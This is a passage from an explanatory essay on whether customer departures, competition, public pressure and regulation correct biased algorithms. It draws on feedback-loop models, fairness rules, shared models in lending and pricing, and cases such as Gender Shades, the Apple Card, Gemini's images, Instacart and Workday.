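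A voice assistant that often misunderstands women comes close to this ideal. A woman can tell that it keeps getting her words wrong without seeing anyone else's results, and she can try a competitor's assistant the same day. The company earns nothing from misunderstanding her. If it trains the assistant on more women's voices, it may also attract women who had given up on such products, and men have no reason to object. Even if she leaves out of annoyance rather than because she thinks the assistant is unfair, the company has the same reason to fix it.

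Women are about half of the potential customers, but a smaller group has much less influence. If speakers of a regional dialect made up 0.5% of a million users worth $60 each, their future business would be worth $300,000. A company whose only reason for a $1 million repair was to keep these customers would rather lose them all than spend the money.

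## How departures change the model and what rivals offer

When a dialect speaker gives up on a voice assistant, the company loses her recordings as well as her money. If it retrains the assistant on its users' speech, the next version will be trained on less of her dialect and may recognize it even less accurately. Departures can therefore make a biased product more biased, contrary to the claim that the market will correct it. Whether leaving helps the person who leaves depends on what rivals offer.

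### How a small group disappears from the data

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out how this spiral happens. Companies usually train a model to minimize its average error. If 90% of a speech recogniser's users are native speakers, cutting their error rate by one point lowers the average by 0.9 points, while the same improvement for everyone else lowers it by 0.1. The model therefore fits native speakers better. Other users get more errors and more of them leave, so they make up a smaller share of the data for the next version, which serves them even worse.

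One equation describes the number of users:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(θ(t))) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and θ(t) is the model they use. Rₖ is the group's average loss, which measures how wrong the model is for its members. The function ν (nu) gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers from the group each round. Next round's users are the current users who stay plus the newcomers.

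In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example, the model guesses a single number for everybody. The right answer is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the guess and the right answer. The guess with the lowest average loss is the average of all users' right answers. The share who stay is exp(−loss), so everyone with a loss of 0 stays, but only 37% of those with a loss of 1 do.

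Suppose the +1 group starts with 1,800 users and the −1 group with 1,200, and each gets 1,000 newcomers per round. The first guess is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. The larger group's loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so 52.7% of its members stay. The smaller group's loss is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, so 23.7% stay. After the newcomers arrive, the groups have 1,949 and 1,284 users, and the next guess moves slightly towards +1.

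| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Larger group's share | Guess | Larger group's loss | Smaller group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60.0% | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1,949 | 1,284 | 60.3% | 0.21 | 0.63 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 1,300 | 61.0% | 0.22 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 2,110 | 1,293 | 62.0% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.54 |

Both groups gain the same number of newcomers, so the smaller group's share shrinks only because the model serves it worse. If its share keeps shrinking, the guess approaches +1 and about 98% of the smaller group's newcomers leave after one round.

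Over the three rounds, the number of users rises from 3,000 to 3,403 and the average loss falls from 0.96 to 0.94, so a manager who watched only these overall figures would think things were going well. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty with speech recognition, which it calls a sampling feedback loop. Once non-native speakers have left, the company gets hardly any data that could reveal the problem.

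One group can outgrow the other even if both start the same size. An even split makes the guess 0, which treats both groups alike, but this balance is unstable. If one group reaches 51% by chance, it will have about 51.1% a round later, and its lead will keep growing. In a simulated classification task, Hashimoto and colleagues started with two groups of 1,000 and a model that was accurate for both. After 500 rounds, one group had almost vanished from the data.

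Whether the spiral occurs depends on how readily users leave and how the guess responds to the groups' shares. If users in the guessing example were quicker to leave, staying with probability exp(−1.5 × loss), a group at 51% would fall back to about 50.9%. Newcomers, who are evenly divided, would make up most of the users in every round and pull the shares back together. But if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best guess jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as that group has any lead, and no pattern of retention can keep the balance stable.

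### If the favoured users left instead

The same equation can also support the market claim. Suppose that half of the +1 users who would otherwise have stayed leave in protest at their advantage. After one round, their group's share falls from 60% to 53.4%, and the smaller group's loss falls from 1.44 to 1.14. After a second round, the +1 group is in the minority, at 48.2%, and the model slightly favours the other group. Routine retraining makes this correction without anyone at the company deciding to make it.

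So the result depends on who leaves. If real users behave like the players in the loan experiments, who left mainly when the system served them badly, their departures will contribute to the spiral.

Even a protest by favoured users would fix only the bias that comes from having too little data on some group. A lender that learned from old files in which officers marked women down could lose half of its male customers and still have the wrong records about women.

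### Which systems learn from their users

The spiral occurs only when a system retrains on its users' data. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see, are the clearest case. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of practitioners at large technology companies, explains that these systems learn from interactions their own recommendations produced, and so risk amplifying disparities. Someone who gets poor recommendations clicks less, so the system learns less about her, even if she keeps her account. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same loop for groups of users whose tastes the system models less accurately.

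Lenders learn less from their customers. They see whether the people they approved repaid, but they never observe what rejected applicants would have done, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. A creditworthy woman whom the lender rejects is missing from its repayment data whether she goes elsewhere or keeps applying. The lender can therefore repeat its mistake for years even if no customer leaves.

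Other systems don't change when users leave. A résumé screener that its developer trained once and never updated stays as biased as it was, and a robo-advisor that learns from market prices doesn't need data from women's accounts. Chatbots are in between. They learn mostly from text that their users didn't write, but a provider may also train on conversations, depending on its policy and the user's settings. The bank's model in Gemalmaz and Yin's loan experiments didn't update either, so those experiments can't show whether real departures would set off the spiral. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest future work on the loop between users' reactions and model updates.

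The evidence for it is mostly mathematical. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated changes in user numbers because they considered a full online experiment too expensive. Their equation assumes that each person decides independently whether to stay, based only on how well the model works for them. Real users also stay because their friends do, or because they have already paid for the year.

### Fairness rules that don't stop the spiral

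A company that notices the problem might impose a standard fairness rule each time it retrains. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, found that several common rules don't stop a group from shrinking, and can make matters worse. They studied these four:

| Rule | What it makes equal | Keeps groups in proportion if errors drive people away? |
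|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | The score each person needs | No |
| Statistical parity | The share of each group that gets a positive decision | No |
| Equal opportunity (in their version) | The share of unqualified people who get a positive decision | No |
| Equalised loss | The average error for each group | Yes |

The first three fail because they equalise the wrong thing. A medical test that flags 10% of men and 10% of women satisfies statistical parity even if it flags the wrong women, and women who get wrong results will stop using it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share starts to fall under one of these rules, it keeps falling. In their simulations, one group sometimes ended up dominating even though more newcomers had joined the other.

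Small differences in retention can produce large differences in group size. A group's size stabilizes when departures equal arrivals, at the number of newcomers per round divided by the share of users who leave each round. If two groups each get 1,000 newcomers per round and the company keeps 90% of one and 80% of the other, the first settles at 10,000 users and the second at 5,000.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a company must know why people leave to choose the right rule. If applicants leave a lender because it rejects them, equal approval rates should work better than equal error rates. Companies rarely know why people leave. Another problem is that a company can equalise loss by making the product worse for the group it used to serve well.

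### Training for the people with the worst results

Hashimoto and colleagues propose changing the goal of training to give more weight to the people for whom the model does badly, a method called distributionally robust optimisation. Training ignores everyone whose loss is below a certain threshold and gives disproportionate weight to large losses above it. The company has to guess how small the smallest group might be but doesn't need to know who belongs to it, which is useful to the many companies that don't record their users' race or sex.

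In the simulated classification task, ordinary training usually failed the shrinking group after about 300 rounds, while the new method kept accuracy for that group at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete tool on Mechanical Turk workers, who retyped tweets written in either African American English or standard American English. The workers said whether they would keep using the tool, and the researchers used their answers to simulate how the two groups would change over time. For African American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. Retention for standard English fell only slightly.

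This is promising, but the workers only said they would stay, and they were typing in an assigned dialect they may not have spoken. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it singles out may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. It can also mistake bad or malicious data for a neglected minority.

Later work questions whether the method keeps the system stable. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) start with a similar spiral. Two groups make up 70% and 30% of users, and each round shifts the mix towards the group with the lower loss. The larger group makes up 74% of users after one round and eventually all of them. The paper argues that standard remedies, including distributionally robust optimisation, can prevent repeated retraining from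 settling, and it proposes replacements designed to avoid this. Hashimoto and colleagues had proved that their method protects small groups over time, but only under a condition that they admit is hard to verify in practice.

Feedback can also give a company a reason to be fair. Valdrighi and colleagues studied how decisions change people's qualifications, but did not consider departures. A loan might pay for training that leads to a raise, or it might become a debt the borrower can't repay. A fairer policy can eventually cost the lender less if approving disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. With credit-score data, some policies that gave fairness little weight turned out worse than fairer ones once borrowers' scores had changed. A lender might therefore correct its system without pressure from customers, but it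 would have to wait for the benefit, and a borrower whose score has risen may take her next loan from a rival.

### What a rival can learn from the people who leave

So far, we have assumed that people who leave don't go to another company. If they go to a rival, it gets their data, which is the best case for the market claim. In the example with right answers of +1 and −1, a second company could attract the smaller group, learn from its data and end up guessing −1. Both groups would then have a loss of zero, which neither could have had while they shared one model.

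*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyses markets where users move to whichever service works better for them and each service retrains on the users it has. The total loss across all users never rises, and the market usually settles with each group using a single service. Small groups can do better than they would with only one provider.

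The gains are uneven, however. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups choosing between two services, then repeatedly split one service in two. Total loss fell as services were added, but some groups did worse. A very small group, like the dialect speakers whose business was worth less than the cost of a repair, can still get terrible results if every service has larger groups to serve.

These results also assume that people respond to quality. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) added habit and brand loyalty in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* and found that services can fall into an "overspecialization trap". A service that suits its existing customers doesn't attract other people, so it never gets the data it needs to serve them. When at least half of users' choices follow habit, a service can perform arbitrarily badly for the population as a whole, even though a model that works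 well for everyone exists. A woman who wants to leave a biased lender might find that its rivals have never learned to judge applicants like her.

A rival can get out of the trap by training its model on the predictions of other companies' models. In a simulation with census data from Alabama, five services predicted whether people had jobs. One of them was right about 60% of the time across the whole population, and training on its rivals' predictions raised this to about 78%, close to what a model trained on everyone achieved. As few as 50 predictions produced most of the gain. But this works only if the rivals' predictions are accurate. For example, a new lender that trained its model on a biased lender's decisions would reproduce the bias.

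Even if a fair rival exists, customers have to recognise it. Suppose a woman leaves the lender that approves 42% of women. She thinks the next lender is equally likely to be just as unfair or to be fair and approve 60%. If it approves her, she should raise the probability that it is fair from 50% to only 59%, and by then she already has her loan.

### Fair lenders in an unfair market

Even if every lender passes a fairness test, customers from one group could still be worse off than those from another. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) call a lender fair if it approves the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. They ask whether creditworthy people from each group are equally likely to get an offer from at least one lender.

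Their main example has two lenders. Each has plenty of data on group 1 and has built its own model for that group. Neither has enough data on group 2, so both buy the same model from an outside company. Suppose every model wrongly rejects 20% of creditworthy applicants, and the two lenders' mistakes about group 1 are unrelated.

| | Wrongly rejected by one lender | Wrongly rejected by both | Gets at least one offer |
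|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 96% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Each lender approves the same share of creditworthy applicants from both groups, so an auditor who examined either lender alone would find nothing wrong. But a creditworthy applicant from group 1 who is rejected by one lender has an 80% chance of approval at the other, while one from group 2 has no chance. As a result, the share who can get a loan is 16 percentage points higher in group 1. In general, if the models wrongly reject a share β of creditworthy applicants, this gap is β(1 − β). With eight more lenders, almost everyone creditworthy in group 1 could get a loan, but the share in group 2 would stay at 80% if all the lenders bought the same model for that group.

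A gap can also appear because lenders don't all serve the same people. If both lenders serve everyone in group 1, but half of group 2 can apply to only one of them, the gap is 8 points even when the models' errors are unrelated. A bank with few branches in minority neighbourhoods could contribute to such a gap even if its software is fair.

Repairing each lender's model separately can make the market less fair. In one of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy people in one group and 20% in another. Both lenders reject the same people in the first group but only some of the same people in the second, so 90% of creditworthy people in each group get an offer from at least one lender. If the lenders then cut the second group's wrongful rejections to 10%, more than 90% of its creditworthy members get an offer, while the first group stays at 90%.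 No creditworthy person is worse off. In another example, a lender repairs its model by wrongly rejecting more people from the group it used to judge perfectly, and no other lender makes those people an offer.

Experiments with about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, suggest that repairing competing lenders' models can increase the market-wide gap with real data too. When two simulated lenders competed for the same borrowers and trained on 300 loans each, repairs increased the gap in more than three-quarters of the runs. With 100,000 loans, they did so in between 16% and 30% of runs. The data didn't include race or sex, so the gap was measured between people with and without a mortgage. The increase could also be tiny, as in one run where the gap grew from 0.02% to 0.44%. These results give a regulator good reason to look at the whole market, but they don't justify a lender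 with plenty of data leaving its bias uncorrected.

### When companies use the same model

The shared-model example raises the question of how often competitors use the same model. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) cites American cases in which hotels, landlords and pork producers were accused of using shared pricing algorithms to keep prices high. Companies can also end up with similar models by buying the same data or starting from the same pre-trained model. Narang and colleagues mention Alpaca and Vicuna, two language models trained on text generated by OpenAI's models. These cases show that sharing happens, but not how common it is among lenders or employers.

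If companies commonly share models, distrust has much less effect. A customer who switches to another bank with the same loan software gets the same decision, and the software's developer loses nothing. Longoni and colleagues found that people who hear about one biased algorithm tend to expect the same of others, and that expectation would be correct when companies share a model.

Shared models can also raise prices. Jo and colleagues analysed two companies that sell the same product and use algorithms to decide who gets a discount. Suppose each algorithm correctly identifies 80% of the customers who would pay full price and 80% of those who can afford only the discounted price. If the algorithms make unrelated mistakes, a customer who would pay full price has a 36% chance of getting a discount from at least one company. If both companies use the same algorithm, that chance falls to 20%.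 For a customer who needs the discount, the risk that neither company offers it rises from 4% to 20%.

The companies may even prefer a worse algorithm if they can share it. A company that charges full price risks losing the sale to a rival's discount, and a shared model removes that risk. In one example, Jo and colleagues assumed that three-quarters of customers would pay full price, that a full-price sale earned three times as much as a discounted one, and that most customers who could afford either price took the cheaper offer. Both companies then earned more with a shared model that was right 60% of the time than with separate models that were right 72% of the time.

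The incentive for two companies to make their offers alike grows as customers become more sensitive to price. This is a problem for the market claim, which relies on customers who compare offers and switch. But the model shows only that companies can end up making their offers alike. When separate models are more accurate, it is also stable for both companies to keep using them, because neither gains by switching to the shared model alone. Jo and colleagues tested the idea by simulating two companies with census data, not by observing a real market, and they studied prices rather than disparities between groups.

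## What public pressure has and has not corrected

Simulations of users and rival lenders leave out most of what pushes a real company to act, including journalists, business buyers, lawsuits and regulators. Six well-known episodes involve these pressures, usually several at once. Four are about a measured or alleged disparity between groups: face-analysis software, a hospital algorithm, the Apple Card and Workday's hiring tools. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card and found no unlawful bias. The other two, Google's Gemini images and Instacart's price tests, angered many people, but neither is a clear case of disparate impact.

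### Outsiders who measured the disparity

The best-documented repair followed an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. In two standard sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers built a more balanced set from pictures of members of parliament. Error rates reached about 35% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 1% for lighter-skinned men.

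The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, without saying which company was which. The New York Times covered the study the following February, and the published version of the study named all three companies. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table compares four groups, darker- and lighter-skinned women and men, and shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates.

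| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 points |

IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, a rate nearly as high as that of the worst products in that audit. Kairos also did badly, although its founder had publicly welcomed the study and spoken of a personal connection to the problem.

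This comparison doesn't prove that naming companies made them improve. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, and the researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name. But the improvements closely matched the criticism. At the three named companies, error rates fell by 18 to 30 points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. It is hard to believe that both would have made the same fix at the same time without the audit.

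There is no public evidence that customers left any of the three companies. Their customers were mostly software developers, who built the face analysis into their own products. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several rivals together put competitive pressure on each, since none wanted to be the one that hadn't improved. This supports a weaker version of the market claim, in which companies act because they expect business buyers to compare products.

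The companies also had little reason to resist the repair. It reduced each product's overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points without making the product less accurate for lighter-skinned men. A lender that profits from a disparity would have much more to lose by correcting it.

In their follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini also found that IBM had made a misleading claim of success. IBM announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but they measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Customers who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

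Even an accurate figure covers only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, wrong matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A wrong match can lead to an arrest, and improving how well software classifies sex does not prevent wrong matches. IBM left the face-recognition business in June 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police for a time. The three companies acted during nationwide protests about policing, which had little to do with dissatisfied customers.

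Researchers also found the bias in the hospital algorithm, but its repair is much harder to trace. Hospitals used the software to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, which hospitals treated as a measure of how ill the patients were. But because Black patients have less access to care, less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

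Patients had almost no chance of noticing this, because they never saw their scores, and someone who doesn't get a call from a nurse has no reason to suspect an algorithm. Hospitals might not have noticed either, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. If a hospital has a fixed number of places, giving one to a sicker Black patient means taking it from someone else, so the patients the software favoured had no reason to ask for a fix.

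The pressure came from the researchers, who approached the developer before they published. The developer found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, and together they tested a version that predicted health as well as cost. In that test, which used existing records, the new version reduced the bias by 84%. This is encouraging, but it is much less clear how many hospitals later used a corrected version, or how many more Black patients got help as a result.

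### Customers who complained

The first public complaint in the Apple Card episode came from someone the card had favoured. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had also been offered far better terms than his wife. Equity theory suggests that favoured customers have more reason to complain than to leave, and these two men did complain. However, they were complaining on behalf of their wives, with whom they shared their money, and Peter has no such tie to Maria.

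Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing. When less prominent customers complained to the regulator, the bank was able to explain its decisions to the regulator's staff, who criticised it for not being more open with the customers.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) came out 16 months after the first tweets. The department analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Men and women with equivalent credit records had similar results. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but they usually had different credit scores. Sometimes only one spouse was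 named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

This undercuts the popular claim that the card gave women lower limits than men whose finances were no better. But it doesn't show that women got the same limits as men on average. The examiners compared people with similar credit records, so they would not have counted a gap that arose because women had less credit history. The regulator wrote that women in the United States still generally qualify for less credit than white men, and at higher cost.

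Public anger made the card's decisions easier to understand. Apple's website began to explain how the bank set credit terms, and in June 2020 the companies started a programme that told some rejected applicants how to qualify. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. These changes may well have kept customers who would otherwise have left, though there are no public figures on how many left. The changes also show that a company can respond sensibly to an accusation of bias that turns out to be mostly mistaken.

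Google reacted even faster in February 2024, when its chatbot Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. The pictures often played down or left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. They went viral, and on Thursday of the same week Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, listed Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, among the critics. On Friday, three weeks after the feature launched, Raghavan (2024) admitted on Google's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

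Nobody lost a loan or a job over these pictures, so this isn't disparate impact in the usual legal sense. If Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people more often than other requests, it served some users worse, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The cause was also unusual, because Google had tuned the system to show a variety of people, partly to avoid the opposite bias, and hadn't allowed for requests where variety made no sense.

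Google suspended Gemini's images of people within days but took about six months to repair the feature, which began to return in late August 2024, at first only for paying users. Removing the whole feature stopped the offensive pictures, but it also kept users from making harmless ones, such as a picture of their own family. If many people left Gemini over this, they didn't hold it back for long, because by May 2026 it had more than a quarter of the market for AI assistants.

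Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, faced a similar reaction in December 2025. It had let some retailers show customers different prices for the same item, from the same store, at the same time. These tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item* (2025). Consumer Reports, the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the media organisation More Perfect Union exposed the tests. They found that nearly 75% of the items they checked had more than one price, according to Shopifreaks' *Instacart ends its controversial dynamic price testing program* (2025).

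Instacart said that the prices were random and didn't depend on data about the customer. If so, there was no disparate impact, because no group did worse than another. A customer who paid more for eggs on Monday might have paid less on Tuesday. People were angry anyway, probably because any of them could have been overcharged. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) estimated that the practice could cost a family up to $1,200 a year.

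Instacart ended all such tests on December 22, about two weeks after the exposé. In its announcement, the company said it had "listened carefully to feedback from our customers" and acknowledged that some now doubted its prices. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, had demanded action the week before, and Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests* gave his demand much of the credit. Consumer Reports also mentions a proposed federal law against some kinds of individualised pricing and a reported investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A week before ending the tests, Instacart had agreed to pay $60 million to settle separate FTC allegations about its fees and marketing.

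All of this happened within about two weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much customers influenced the decision. Instacart had good reason to worry about them, since a shopper who distrusts its prices can drive to the store, but it had just as good a reason to please the FTC. The tests involved only a small number of retailers, so ending them probably cost Instacart little and wouldn't have taken much pressure from either customers or the FTC.

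### Applicants who can only sue

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He said its algorithm discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He wasn't a Workday customer, so he couldn't respond by taking his business to a competitor.

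In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination against Workday, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Claims under California law survived because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

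Workday is now trying to break up the case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, 2026. One opposes further nationwide claims about race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The other asks the judge to dissolve the age collective. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If the judge dissolves the collective, the 15,000 claimants would have to sue individually, and few would pay a lawyer to do that over a job they didn't get.

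No court has found that Workday's software is biased, so there may be nothing to repair. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. These may be good legal arguments, but they also show how hard it is for an applicant to know whom to blame, because the employer and the developer can each point to the other.

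There is also no sign that employers have left in large numbers. Workday told the court that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. We can't tell from that number how many would have signed up without the lawsuit, but Workday still has many customers after nearly four years of bad publicity. Employers might still demand changes in private, especially if they fear that applicants will sue them next.

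### The threat of liability

A company that changes an algorithm because it fears a lawsuit may prefer to say that it listened to its customers. Knowing the legal risk companies faced at the time therefore helps in judging how much the market has corrected.

In the United States, the threat of federal action has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, August 2026) reported that the FTC had stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. The new federal rule on credit and the Justice Department's opinion against the employment guidelines are part of the same retreat.

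The courts could still reverse some of this. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the credit rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Private employment claims also continue, including against Workday.

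States and cities have been adding rules of their own while the European Union has postponed some of its duties. This is the position in early December 2026:

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Bans AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |
| New York City | Requires bias audits of automated hiring tools | In force, but a state audit found weak enforcement |
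| Connecticut | Stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims | In force since October 2026 |
| Colorado | Sets duties for automated systems that influence important decisions | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |
| California | Sets privacy rules for automated decisions | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |
| European Union | Sets duties for high-risk AI, including hiring and credit systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

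AI Law Tracker lists the Illinois law as in effect, and Mills describes the Connecticut rule as the strictest state rule of its kind. New York City can fine companies up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but the fines are a weak deterrent if the city rarely looks for violations.

Colorado replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with a narrower one before the original took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The original tried to protect consumers by putting duties on developers and others. *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026) dates the change to May 14, 2026. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents it as a shift of attention from the technology to its results.

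Enforcement may also be lenient. Colorado's attorney general has said that his office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Disparate impact is often unintentional, so a company with an ordinary biased model has little to fear if he keeps this promise. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise isn't binding. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was already on hold because Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the earlier law in court.

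In Europe, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, documentation and human oversight, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 delayed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Existing European discrimination law applies in the meantime.

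These changes provide a rough test of whether the market corrects unfair algorithms. If American companies keep fixing unintended biases while federal agencies ignore them, customers and the press probably have more influence than they have been credited with. If the fixes stop, fear of the government may have driven the earlier ones more than customers or the press did. State laws and private lawsuits will make the result harder to interpret, and researchers would need to know about fixes that companies don't announce.

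### Fast corrections and slow ones

The table sorts the six episodes by how easily people could notice the problem.

| Episode | Who could notice | First change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini images | Any user who asked for a picture | Within days |
| Instacart prices | Shoppers who compared the same basket | About two weeks after the exposé |
| Apple Card limits | Couples who compared their limits | Within days, for two women |
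| Face analysis | Someone with a suitable set of photographs | 66 to 190 days |
| Hospital algorithm | Someone with thousands of patients' records | A corrected version in tests, but unclear use in hospitals |
| Workday | Possibly nobody outside the company and its customers | None known after more than three years |

Companies acted faster when ordinary customers could see the problem. The offended group was also large in the two quickest company-wide changes, since any shopper could have paid Instacart's higher prices and white people are a majority of Americans. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because IBM and Microsoft both made a real improvement for darker-skinned women, who were probably a small share of the people in the photographs those companies' customers analysed.

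The kind of change seems to matter at least as much. Google switched off a feature, Instacart ended an experiment and Goldman Sachs raised two credit limits, all of which a manager can order in an afternoon. Microsoft and Face++ had to build better software, which took about six months. Google needed roughly as long to bring its pictures back. So the fast cases may be fast mainly because the companies had something easy to stop. An insurer can't stop setting prices while it looks for a fairer way to do it.

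How quickly companies responded had little to do with how much harm people suffered. A sick patient who misses out on extra care loses far more than someone who gets a silly picture of a medieval king, yet the picture got the quicker response. This weakens the case that public pressure will find the worst problems first. There is also no good evidence in any of the six episodes that departing customers forced the change. People complained, researchers published, politicians wrote letters, and companies may have worried about what customers would do next. That worry could be a form of market discipline, but it depends on someone finding the problem and publicizing it.

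### The cases nobody hears about

Six famous episodes are a poor guide to how often companies repair biased systems, because a case usually becomes famous only after somebody has found the bias and the press has covered it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose 100 companies have biased systems. Outsiders test ten of them, newspapers write about four, and three of those four make a repair. Someone who knows only the newspaper stories will think public pressure works 75% of the time, when it has corrected 3% of the biased systems. In the face-analysis case, without the second audit, the public would have heard only about three companies that improved. Few people would have known that Amazon and Kairos were still misclassifying between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

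The sample also leaves out successes. Amazon itself discovered that an experimental tool for scoring job applications marked women down, and abandoned it before the public heard about it. Other companies have presumably fixed biased systems without saying so, perhaps to avoid lawsuits over past bias. In the year before its Apple Card report, the New York regulator also found and corrected problems at other lenders through routine examinations, probably without the lenders' customers ever knowing. These problems included poor fair-lending training and loan officers with too much discretion.
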